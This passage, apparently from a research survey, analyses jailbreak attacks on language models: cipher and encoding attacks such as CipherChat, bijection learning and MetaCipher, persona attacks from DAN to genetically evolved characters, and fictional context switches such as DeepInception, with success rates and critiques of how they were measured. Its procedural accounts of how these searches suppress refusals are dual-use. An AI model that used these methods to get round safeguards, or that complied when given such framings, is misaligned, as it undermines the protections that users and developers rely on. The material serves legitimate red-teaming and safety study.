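| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

(SelfCipher, despite its name, involves no encoding.)

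Results varied a lot by domain. English ASCII got unsafe replies from GPT-4 72.1% of the time on average across all 11 domains. The rate was close to 100% in some domains, including insults and mental health, and lower for privacy. In Chinese, the best cipher averaged 45.2%.

The paper's title comes from the gap between the two models. In the ASCII row, much of that gap came from GPT-3.5 producing a valid reply only about half the time. If the unsafe replies were all among the valid ones, about 78% of its valid replies were unsafe (37.2 divided by 48), compared with 68% for GPT-4. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 was no more cautious than GPT-4 once it could follow the conversation, but the estimate is rough because the validity figures rest on 50 replies each. Both models could read SelfCipher easily, however, and GPT-4 was still unsafe almost twice as often. Yuan and colleagues attribute that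 to GPT-4 being better at following instructions.

GPT-4's skill with the Caesar cipher was also narrow. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), it decoded shifts of 1, 3 and 13 correctly at least half the time, and every other shift less than 3% of the time. Those three shifts are the most common in web text, because tutorials use 1 and 3 as examples and forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-3.5 was right 21% of the time at a shift of 13 and never at other shifts, which explains its failure in CipherChat. If CipherChat had used a shift of 5, GPT-4 would probably have looked safe too.

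### SelfCipher, the cipher that encodes nothing

SelfCipher keeps CipherChat's role text and its three harmful examples but leaves out the cipher. The role text mentions an undefined "Cipher Code", and the examples, the request and the reply are all in ordinary language. SelfCipher still got unsafe replies from GPT-4 on 70.9% of the English-language requests about crimes, about as many as the real ciphers did. A program that scored replies by whether they were in cipher would have scored almost all of these successes as zero.

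Yuan and colleagues then changed one component at a time. The table shows GPT-4's share of unsafe replies on the same set. A dash means that GPT-4 produced almost no valid replies.

| Cipher | Full prompt | No role text | No examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 55.3% | 60.8% | – | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 73.4% | 52.8% | – | 25.6% |
| ASCII codes | 68.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
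| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Removing either the role text or the harmful examples from SelfCipher reduces the unsafe share almost to zero. Replacing "Cipher Code" with "English" in the role text also lowered it to 1.0%.

The SelfCipher paper suggests that language models have a "secret cipher" that the prompt brings out, and reports that GPT-4 sometimes exchanged strings that looked like code. But most of the exchange was in plain language, and replacing "Cipher Code" with other terms also produced unsafe replies. The paper also offers a simpler explanation. Safety training was mainly in natural language, so a prompt that announces another kind of communication can weaken refusals even if nobody then uses it. On that reading, SelfCipher is closer to a persona than to a cipher, because the model plays an expert in an unusual conversation and the examples show how that expert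 answers.

The encoding contributes to CipherChat's success beyond what role play and examples explain. With harmless examples in place of harmful ones, Caesar still got unsafe replies to 25.6% of requests and Morse to 39.7%, while SelfCipher got 1.0% with the same role text. Most of that difference must come from the encoding. For ASCII, the harmful examples seem essential, because the unsafe share fell to 2.0% without them. But the same kind of examples in plain text, with no cipher prompt, achieved only 1.0%, so the ASCII attack worked well only when it combined the examples with the cipher.

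Results on other models also suggest that a model able to read a cipher won't necessarily misbehave in it. Claude 2 gave valid ASCII replies 96% of the time, and none of its replies were unsafe. Every model could read SelfCipher, but the share of unsafe replies was 70% on Falcon-Chat, a large open model, 6% on Claude 2 and zero on the largest Llama 2 model.

### Custom and layered ciphers

A developer can add well-known ciphers to the safety training data, so attackers turned to ciphers that nobody had used before. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues made up an alphabet in which each letter stands for another letter chosen at random, but GPT-4 could not use it even after more than ten examples.

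A year later, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried again on newer models in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*. They first measured how well the models decoded harmless sentences. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together decoded 45% of sentences in common ciphers such as Base64, 25% in uncommon ones, and 16% in ciphers that the researchers had designed or adapted. Success was about 23 points lower when random characters replaced the letters of the sentence, so the models were partly guessing the text from context rather than only applying the cipher's rule.

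Their attack, ACE (Attacks using Custom Encryptions), encodes the request with one of five less familiar ciphers. Some are very simple, such as spelling each word backwards. The most effective, word substitution, swaps certain words for unrelated ones and gives the model the list of swaps. If "water" stands for "paint" and "plants" for "fences", then "water the plants" means "paint the fences". The researchers also added a sentence to each request to encourage a detailed answer.

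GPT-4o read familiar ciphers most easily, but they were among the least useful to an attacker. The model decoded all 50 requests in Base64 and gave unsafe answers to 10% of them. With word substitution, it decoded 98% and gave unsafe answers to 40%. Handa and colleagues conclude that developers had already trained their models on the common encodings.

LACE, the layered version, applies a second cipher on top of word substitution. On GPT-4o, substituting words and reversing the letters of each word each had a 40% success rate alone, and combining them raised it to 78%. The following table compares the four target models and includes a baseline that used only the nudging sentence.

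| Target model | No cipher | Word substitution | Best layered cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 54% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 88% | 46% |

Layering helped on GPT-4o and hurt on the other three models, which could decode almost none of the layered text. The cipher accounts for the whole effect on GPT-4o but only part of it on the small Llama model. Word substitution succeeded on 88% of requests to that Llama model, the paper's highest figure, but the nudging sentence had succeeded on 66% without a cipher (first column).

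The 78% is the highest score among twelve layered variants, all tested on the same 50 requests, so it is probably a little too high. But luck alone doesn't explain it, since all six variants that used word reversal or a 13-letter shift scored at least 60%.

Some of the scores are hard to explain by decoding ability. The small Llama model decoded only 6% of requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, yet the judge marked 72% of its answers unsafe. Handa and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found that models often recover part of a sentence and infer the rest, which may account for much of the gap. The nudging sentence could also have hinted at the topic. The judge was a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, and any safe answers it wrongly marked unsafe would count as successes.

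### Bijection learning as a search

ACE depended on people inventing new ciphers, whereas *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) used a program to generate them. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so each letter has its own code and the encoding can be reversed. There are 26 factorial ways to rearrange the alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶, so no developer could train a model on all of them.

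The program draws a random mapping, teaches it to the model with an explanation and ten translated examples, and then sends the encoded request. It decodes the reply with the inverse mapping, and a second model corrects small spelling mistakes. If the attack fails, the program starts again with a new mapping.

Two settings control the difficulty, dispersion and the length of each code. Dispersion is the number of letters that the cipher changes, so 0 means plain English and 26 means that every letter changes. For example, a mapping with a dispersion of 3 could send "a" to "t", "t" to "e" and "e" to "a", which turns "water the plants" into the still partly legible "wtear eha pltnes". Replacing each letter with a two-digit number makes the text harder to read, and longer numbers make it harder still.

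This is a very simple search. The proposer draws mappings at random from all those at a chosen difficulty, and the program stops at the first success. Failures don't affect later draws, so the method relies on making many independent tries. If a new mapping worked one time in ten, 20 mappings would produce at least one success 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Real requests differ in how hard they are to break, so the gains from more tries level off, and the researchers set the number of tries at about that point.

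With up to 20 mappings per request, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With up to 40, it succeeded on 59.1% of requests to GPT-4o. Eleven earlier ciphers and encodings were given fewer tries in total, and at least one of them worked on 20.9% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% of requests to GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues report that repeated sampling more than doubled the single-try success rate on every model, so one mapping per request must have worked on fewer than 44% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They add that even a single try did better than the earlier methods on most models.

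The researchers counted harmful replies more strictly than most work did at the time. GPT-4o-mini first marked each decoded reply as safe or unsafe. It produced a high proportion of false positives, which people removed by reading the replies marked unsafe. A reply counted only if it was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific.

The attack also used a lot of tokens. Each prompt took roughly 25,000 to 50,000, mostly for the examples, so 20 tries on a single request could use up to a million.

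### Too easy or too hard

Huang and colleagues varied the dispersion on two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, using 35 requests with six tries each. The attack worked best in the middle of the range. At low dispersion the models understood the request and usually refused it. At high dispersion they rarely refused, but they wrote gibberish, repeated a phrase, or echoed the request without answering it.

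A successful attack requires the model to read the cipher well enough to answer and also not to refuse. As the cipher gets harder, the chance of the model reading it falls and the chance of it not refusing rises. Take some invented numbers for a weak and a strong model:

| Cipher | Weak model reads it | Strong model reads it | No refusal if read | Success, weak | Success, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
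| Easy | 95% | 98% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 70% | 95% | 50% | 35% | 48% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 90% | 9% | 54% |

The medium cipher works best against the weak model, and the hard cipher works best against the strong one. When each model faces its most effective cipher, the strong model is more vulnerable, even though both refuse equally often once they understand the request. LACE showed the same pattern with real models, since the second layer helped the attack only on the model that could still decode the text.

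Huang and colleagues found that the more capable model in each family they compared had the higher peak. Gemini models were an exception. They showed no peak, and the attack kept improving as the mapping got easier. GPT-4o was another exception, because the attack on it changed only eight letters even though it was one of the strongest models in the study. The researchers had run their full sweeps of the settings on the cheaper models, so a harder mapping might have worked better on GPT-4o.

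Berezin and colleagues instead varied the difficulty by changing how much help the prompt gave with the puzzle. The hardest level included no hint, and the easiest explained how to solve it. Some models complied most often at the hardest level and others at the easiest. Riddles and code puzzles generally worked better than the Caesar and Atbash ciphers.

It is less clear why a harder cipher suppresses refusals. Huang and colleagues propose computational overload, in which translating in both directions leaves the model less capacity to detect that a request is harmful. They support this by showing that the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fall steadily as the mapping gets harder. They contrast this explanation with mismatched generalisation, in which the cause is an unfamiliar kind of input.

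Their experiments don't separate these explanations, because a mapping that changes more letters both takes more work and looks less like ordinary text. Handa and colleagues' results give some support to mismatched generalisation. GPT-4o decoded Base64, the 13-letter shift and word substitution almost perfectly, so none of them seems to have overloaded it, but it gave unsafe answers to 10%, 24% and 40% of the requests respectively. A cipher's familiarity apparently matters even when the model can read it easily. But a decoding score near 100% can hide differences in effort, so overload may still play a part.

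Shift ciphers would allow a cleaner test. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* points out that a shift's difficulty depends on its size and its familiarity depends on how often people use it online. Shifts of 12 and 13 are almost equally difficult, but only 13 is common. If a model could decode both and refused much less often at 12 than at 13, overload would be a poor explanation.

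The range of ciphers that models can read has grown quickly. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested six models on four datasets, with tasks rewritten using either a reversible or an irreversible substitution. The models did slightly but consistently better on the reversible version, which suggests that they were working out the code from the examples. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, and that stronger Claude models lose less accuracy under a cipher. Writing an answer in code is harder than reading a question in it, and *All Code, No Thought*, which tested 28 ciphers, found that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop sharply when models reason in encoded text. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau,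 September 2026) reported that several newer commercial models can pick up an unfamiliar cipher without extra training, and that their refusals can weaken when they use it.

### Choosing a cipher by feedback

The best cipher depends on the target model, so it helps an attacker to learn which one works best on it. In bijection learning, a person sets the cipher's difficulty in advance. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of cipher with reinforcement learning.

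MetaCipher chooses from 21 known ciphers and encodes only the words that reveal a request's harmful purpose. The model replies in plain English, with numbered placeholders where those words would go, and a program puts the words back before a judge scores the reply. The goal is therefore a reply without the revealing words, which is easier for the model to write than one entirely in cipher.

The search depends on why an attempt failed. A judge model sorts each reply into one of four outcomes, and each has a reward:

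- A successful answer earns 1.
- An answer that is on the right subject but too general earns 0.5.
- A refusal earns 0.
- A reply that shows the model decoded the words wrongly earns −1.

The program uses these rewards to keep a running estimate of how well each cipher works for a given target model and type of request. It usually picks a cipher with a high estimate, does not repeat one on the same request, and adjusts its estimates for ciphers that have had similar results in the past. A wrong decoding earns a lower reward than a refusal because it means the cipher is too hard for the model. A score that recorded only success or failure would not distinguish a cipher that was too hard from one that the model decoded before refusing the request.

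Chen and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and allowed ten attempts per request. MetaCipher succeeded on 88% of requests with Falcon3-10B, 68% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten ACE and LACE ciphers, one per attempt, succeeded on 42%, 22% and 3% respectively. On a second set of 100 requests, MetaCipher succeeded on 96% or more with all three models, but there the same judge was used to guide the search and to count the successes.

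Most of this success came from having several tries and from parts of the prompt other than the choice of cipher. Chen and colleagues tested a version that picked an untried cipher at random on the 400 requests of HarmBench. It succeeded on 72% of requests to Falcon3 and 71% to InternLM2.5, another open model, compared with 83% and 78% for the full method, which learned which cipher to choose. A version that began with no earlier data on the target reached 76% and 73%, so the program could learn some of what it needed during the attack.

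MetaCipher surrounds the encoded request with unrelated harmless questions and asks the model to begin its reply by agreeing, which is the usual proxy goal. Removing the harmless questions cut success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60% to 13%, but on Claude 3.7 Sonnet success rose from 68% to 72%. On Gemini at least, the questions affected success more than anything the program learned about ciphers.

The attack failed on Falcon3 in various ways, but on the two commercial models most failures were refusals and few were wrong decodings. By 2025, strong models could read most of the ciphers in the pool, and the attack usually failed because they recognised the request and refused it.

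## Getting the model to adopt a persona

In a persona jailbreak, the attacker describes a character, such as a boastful pirate or a crooked salesman, and asks the model to answer as that character would. Unlike a cipher, this changes who appears to be writing the reply rather than how it is written. If the character would happily say something that the model normally declines to say, the model has to say it to play the part well.

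### Why a character can displace a refusal

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict what many different characters would say, and later training as teaching it to play one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant who refuses harmful requests. A pirate in a novel rarely apologises and cites a policy, so a model predicting a pirate's next line is unlikely to produce those words. If the secret-word model plays a pirate who shows his treasure to everyone, staying in character makes it more likely to reveal the word "marigold", while the developer's order makes it more likely to refuse.

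Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' activations across them. The activations differed mainly in how closely they resembled those of the default assistant. The researchers then asked the models to play a role in one message and sent a harmful question in the next. The models gave harmful answers more often in roles further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was only part of the explanation, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

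Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured how much the model's activations differed between the two. When a role-play prompt succeeded, the difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength over the words of the request, but only 9–14% at the point where the reply begins. When the model refused despite the role play, 26–30% remained at that point. The model therefore seems to represent the request as harmful even when it answers, but this information has less influence on the reply.

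Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, reached a similar conclusion by editing activations directly. They found a direction that corresponds to a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Removing the direction at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, but removing a direction where it has just been added mostly undoes the edit. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there changed nothing. This is better evidence that the persona direction itself suppresses refusals. Many of the steered replies were still of little use to an attacker. Only 42% counted as getting past the refusal, and 56% were incoherent or leaked only fragments.

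### From DAN to invented biographies

Users of ChatGPT discovered persona attacks within weeks of its release. The best-known character was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an AI system supposedly free of all rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, many of which combined a character with other tricks. The prompts came from 803 accounts, and 28 of these kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, which was already a search with feedback, done by hand. The five most effective prompts succeeded on about 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

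Developers responded to the jailbreak prompts users shared, and after a ChatGPT update in November 2023, about 71% of those prompts had success rates below 10%. But the fix depended heavily on exact wording, since changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

DAN prompts openly tell the model to ignore its rules, which makes them easy to recognise. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) instead gave the model a long biography of an untrustworthy character and let it infer how that person would answer. The target model usually wrote the biography itself, so that the character matched the model's own associations. In a new conversation, the researchers presented the biography, addressed the model as the character, and asked for the forbidden information during the role play. They got it for 38 of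 40 questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo and all 40 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, counting three answers that came with a warning.

Collu and colleagues later automated the procedure with a second model and made 20 attempts per question. At least one attempt succeeded on 39 of the 40 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on all 40 with GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, the helper model refused to write the final message in 113 of 800 attempts, which the researchers discarded, although an attacker would count them as failures. They also noticed that models tended to drop the role when a request was too explicit, so the attack depends on both the character and phrasing the question to suit it.

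### Persona modulation

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had already automated a simpler version. Their method has four stages:

1. Choose a category of harm, such as disinformation.
2. Write a question in that category.
3. Invent a character who would gladly answer it.
4. Write a prompt that gets the target model to play that character.

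A person carries out the first stage and GPT-4, acting as the attacker model, does the rest. For each of 43 categories, GPT-4 wrote one question, five characters and three prompts per character. The researchers sampled three replies to each prompt, which gave 1,935 replies per target model. Generating the 45 replies for a category took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3.

GPT-4 was also the main target and the judge. It classified 42.5% of its own replies as harmful when it was playing a character, compared with 0.23% (two of 860) when it received the question alone. With the same prompts, 61.0% of Claude 2's replies and 35.9% of Vicuna-33B's were harmful.

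The judge probably undercounted harmful replies. In a sample of 300 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of those the judge classified as harmful were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the same error rates hold for the main experiment, the true figure for GPT-4 is nearer 59% (0.425 × 0.91 / 0.66).

A more serious problem is that the questions were innocuous, because GPT-4 would not write openly harmful ones. The example for disinformation was "How might someone spread their perspective widely?", which any model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The 0.23% therefore does not measure how well GPT-4 refused. The judge checked only whether a reply contained harmful content related to the category, so a reply could count as a success if the character expressed an ugly opinion.

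The results by category fit this reading. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 96% of the time for promoting xenophobia and 81% for sexism, but only 10% for computer malware and 3% for theft. Personas readily got the models to express attitudes but were much less effective at getting them to give practical help. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the questions don't always capture the intended harm, and that the judging doesn't consider whether a reply contains anything a search engine wouldn't provide.

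Later tests of these prompts have had mixed results. Collu and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack and failed, because the model kept flagging the prompts as violations of its usage policies. However, Lu and colleagues ran 1,100 combinations of character and question from the persona-modulation dataset on their three open models and got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone.

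Persona modulation automates prompt writing but doesn't search for better prompts. GPT-4 writes each character without seeing how earlier ones performed, and the researchers didn't select the best replies. They found that a person who adjusted the characters and continued the conversation could get harmful replies in almost every category, spending 10 to 30 minutes on each. A program that learned from failed characters might do the same without the person.

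### Breeding characters with a genetic algorithm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a program in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*. It looks for one character description that works across many requests, so the description does not mention any particular harm.

The search starts with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films. GPT-4o removes the names and histories, leaving only personality and manner of speaking. In each generation, a language model makes five new descriptions by blending random pairs (crossover) and five more by rewording, expanding or shortening single descriptions (mutation). The program tests the ten new descriptions on 200 harmful requests, ranks all 45 and keeps the best 35. Running 40 generations took about four and a half hours.

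The "best" descriptions here are those that lead to the fewest refusals. A small classifier labels each reply as a refusal or not, and a description's score is the share of requests refused. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because it was faster and cheaper than judging harm.

The following invented example shows one generation with a population of three. The target is the secret-word model, and the program sends it 20 different requests for the word.

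| Description | Origin | Refusals | Word revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict librarian who loves rules | Existing | 19 | 0 |
| A cheerful gardener who chats about flowers | Existing | 12 | 2 |
| A forgetful sailor who tells tall tales | Existing | 14 | 1 |
| A cheerful sailor who tells tall tales about flowers | Crossover | 6 | 1 |
| A forgetful sailor who answers in three words | Mutation | 15 | 4 |

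The program keeps the three descriptions with the fewest refusals: the cheerful sailor, the gardener and the original sailor. It discards the sailor of few words, although the model revealed the secret most often with that description. The cheerful sailor now ranks first because the model, when playing it, tells a story about tulips whenever someone asks for the word.

Something similar happened in the real experiment. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with one reply to each. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the replies were harmful, and people agreed with 95 of 100 of its verdicts.

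| Form of the request | Refused, no persona | Refused, with persona | Harmful, no persona | Harmful, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| In a hand-written jailbreak template | 97.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 25.4% |
| In transliterated Arabic | 74.6% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 68.1% |
| Reworded with a persuasive justification | 59.8% | 0.8% | 48.1% | 68.1% |

On plain requests, the evolved character eliminated nearly all refusals but barely changed the rate of harmful replies, which rose from 4.8% to 5.0%, a difference of one reply. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a playful character responded to a request about identity theft by joking about the subject and offering tips on password managers. The classifier detected no refusal, so the character description received the maximum score.

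The search in effect selected for joking. By the last generation on GPT-4o, 30 of the 35 descriptions called for self-deprecating humour, up from 3 at the start. A whimsical character can refuse without using any stock refusal phrases, and the fitness measure scores such a refusal as highly as compliance.

The persona was more useful when combined with other attacks, where it raised success rates by 15 to 27 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it makes the model less likely to refuse, and the other attack then draws out the content. But the average severity of the replies, which the judge also rated from 1 to 5, hardly changed, going from 3.10 to 3.13 for persuasive rewording. The judge counted a reply as harmful if any part of it was, so many of the extra successes may have been only mildly harmful. Adding a persona also didn't always help. On GPT-4o, with a second set of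 1,200 requests, it reduced the success rate of the hand-written template from 43% to 41%.

The obvious remedy is to select for harmful answers. When Zhang and colleagues did this on GPT-4o-mini, the best character got harmful answers to 45% of the second set of requests, compared with 29% for the character selected for few refusals. But adding the new character to persuasive rewording left the success rate at about 44%, while adding the other character raised it to 53%. They suspect that the new character had become too specialised to combine well with another attack.

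Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, also targeted harmful answers, using a genetic algorithm that records each description's ancestors. It credits those ancestors with part of the description's success, so it can return to a parent whose descendants did well even after that parent has dropped out of the population, which an ordinary genetic algorithm cannot do. It also gives a bonus to descriptions that it has rarely used. The researchers compared it with Zhang and colleagues' algorithm on two small open models, using the same starting characters and number of generations.

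On AdvBench requests, which the search did not use, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 0% of the time without a persona, 82% with personas from the older algorithm and 96% with personas from the new one. Llama-3.1-8B did so 1%, 43% and 44% of the time, respectively. The family tree therefore helped on Qwen but made almost no difference on Llama. The same classifier guided the new search and scored the results, which may inflate them. Even so, a search that rewards harmful answers can clearly find characters that produce more than evasive jokes.

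### Being in character as a proxy goal

None of these attacks rewards the model for staying in character. Persona modulation uses no score, and the two genetic searches score refusals or harm. A program could easily measure how well the model stays in character by counting a pirate's typical words, or by using a small classifier to rate how closely the reply matches the persona's description. Either method would give partial credit to a reply that starts as a pirate and ends as an assistant. An attacker with access to the model's weights could replace "Sure, here is" with an opening line in the pirate's voice and run the usual gradient search.

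Such a goal would be easy to reach, because developers train models to play roles on request, but it is far less certain that a model in character will produce harmful content. If every reply that isn't a refusal counts as being in character, and all the harmful replies are among them, the evolved persona's success rate on plain AdvBench requests is about 0.99 (the share of replies in character) × 0.05 (the share of those that are harmful). With persuasive rewording, it is about 0.99 × 0.69. The persona brings the first factor close to one in both cases, but the second depends on what else is in the prompt.

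A reply can be in character and still useless, and optimizing harder for the persona can make this worse. When Lu and colleagues edited activations to move models away from the default assistant, persona jailbreaks became only slightly more successful. With stronger edits, reply quality fell, and two of the three models shifted to mystical, poetic prose. A search that rewarded theatrical language would probably find similar replies.

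Characters can also refuse in their own words, so counting refusals by set phrases is unreliable. *PersonaHate* (2026), which used personas to generate data for hate speech research, counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". Personas reduced the refusal rate from 96% to 30% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 88% on Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the drop for GPT-4o-mini may come from replies like the joke about identity theft, in which the model declined without using a listed phrase.

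A persona's effect may also fade over a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with assigned personas initially followed more harmful requests than models without them, but refused more of these requests as the conversation went on, approaching the behaviour of models without a persona. From the start, the models with personas also refused harmless requests more often than those without, so a persona does not simply make a model more permissive.

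### Separating the character from the rest of the prompt

Persona prompts are long and usually contain more than a character. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Many also set rules for the answer or give an excuse for asking the question. SelfCipher, which uses the cipher prompt without an actual cipher, likewise needed both its role text and its examples to work. The success of a persona prompt is therefore weak evidence that the persona itself caused the model to comply.

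To find out, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts with professional settings, such as academic analysis and military intelligence, and divided each into three parts. One part gave the model a role and an assignment, another presented the request as belonging to a scenario, and the last set out the task and rules for the answer. They tested every combination of these parts with 457 harmful requests on three open models. The table gives the average share of replies that complied harmfully.

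| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Rules | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and rules | 50.9% |
| Scenario and rules | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The full prompt raised harmful compliance by 66 percentage points, and the scenario and rules without the persona raised it by about 52. The persona alone added less than 4 points, but it added 25 when the rules were already there, 31 when the scenario was, and 14 when both were. Averaged over every order in which the parts could be added, the persona contributed 15 points, the scenario 24 and the rules 27.

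Adding a part also makes the prompt longer, and the experiment had no version with neutral filler of the same length. Collu and colleagues' test with names reduces this problem, because swapping one name for another barely changes the length. They told the models to play a person identified only by a name, which was either a common one or one that a model had invented for a villain. The table shows how many of the 40 questions got a dangerous answer, with or without a warning.

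| Instruction | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1 | 0 |
| Play "James Smith" | 5 | 14 |
| Play "Marcus Blackwood" | 27 | 27 |
| Play a character with a full biography | 38 | 40 |

Asking the model to play any character had some effect, especially on Gemini. The sinister name had a much larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and prompt length can't explain that. What a name suggests also depends on the model. When given the name "Dr. Cynthia Harrington", which was generated for a propagandist, Gemini answered 19 questions without a warning and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one. The effect of adding a full biography is harder to interpret, because the biography made the prompt longer and came with a longer role play.

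A persona can also make a model refuse more often. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a "Safety Monitor" persona that raised refusals of the attacks in JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. Extra text or role playing alone is therefore not enough to weaken refusals, and the character's content matters too. In the prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues took apart, though, the character's content mattered less than the scenario and the rules around it.

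## Moving the request into a fictional or other context

Chowdhury and colleagues separated the persona from the scenario. The scenario is a context switch, which changes the situation that the request seems to belong to, while a persona changes who is speaking. Telling the secret-word model that it is a boastful pirate gives it a persona. Asking it for the next scene of a play, in which a thief questions a gardener about a password, switches the context. Many prompts do both, for instance by having the model speak as the gardener.

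### Where researchers draw the lines

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreak prompts that users had shared by April 2023. They sorted them into ten patterns and grouped the patterns into three types:

- Pretending changes the context but keeps the intention. The model still answers a question, but inside a game or an experiment.
- Attention shifting changes both. The model continues a text or predicts a program's output, and the forbidden answer appears along the way.
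- Privilege escalation tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply.

A prompt could belong to several types. Pretending occurred in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%), privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in five. The 97% figure overstates how common context switching was, because most of the pretending was role play. The paper's counts of attempts imply that 70 prompts asked the model to play a character and only two posed as a research experiment. A story prompt counts as pretending if it asks a character a question within a scene, and as attention shifting if it asks the model to continue the scene.

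Later taxonomies also put personas and fiction together. Giarrusso and colleagues group both in a family with "benign context framing", which presents the request as research or a game. Their participants used techniques from this family in 696 of 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of those, compared with 6.4% of the 110 conversations that used no technique. Benign context framing was the only technique that succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks.

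*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections, which are texts that override the instructions an application has given its model. It also groups personas with fiction and games, but excludes claims about the real world from that group. Under its rules, an invented world changes the situation in which the model judges a request, while a claim to be doing research gives the model a reason to comply and so counts as social engineering. It puts fabricated conversation turns in a separate class because they disguise where the text came from.

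### What the model treats as its task

In a story, the model's task is to write the next scene, and the forbidden content becomes a plot detail. For example, when a thief asks a gardener for the password, the model can complete the scene by having the gardener reveal it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) suggest in *DeepInception* that models have learned descriptions of crimes from their training text and may treat a criminal process as plot once it appears in a story.

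Their own attack uses a story within a story. It asks the model to write characters who make up stories of their own, by default with five characters and five layers of science fiction. The characters in each layer contribute a step towards the goal, and the model then summarises what they decided. In a harmless version, gardeners tell tales about other gardeners, each of whom offers a clue to a secret flower.

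On Llama-2, combining a fictional scene with layers produced more harmful replies than either did alone. Going from one layer to five helped, but with too many layers the replies sometimes no longer addressed the original goal, and ciphers have a similar limit.

A game or piece of work gives the model something to finish, such as a half-filled table or an incomplete program, and can also distract it from the attacker's question. In Liu and colleagues' tests, prompts that asked ChatGPT to predict a program's output had the lowest success rate of the ten patterns, partly because it sometimes explained the code instead. Excluding two topics on which ChatGPT answered every question without a jailbreak, these prompts succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 83% for role play. However, only two of the prompts used a program.

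In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, an August 2027 conference paper, Peng, Rong and colleagues compared contexts by their effect inside Llama-3.1-8B. For each of twelve contexts, they calculated the average difference in activations between harmful requests with and without the context. They then scaled that difference to a fixed strength, added it to the activations for plain requests, and used a trained probe to score how strongly the model was inclined to refuse.

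| Context | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 |
| A playwright's villain | −2.4 |
| A police officer's public safety material | −2.2 |
| A table to fill in | 3.2 |
| DeepInception's nested story | 3.7 |
| A program to complete | 4.2 |
| A question about the past | 7.4 |
| Minutes of a committee meeting | 9.4 |

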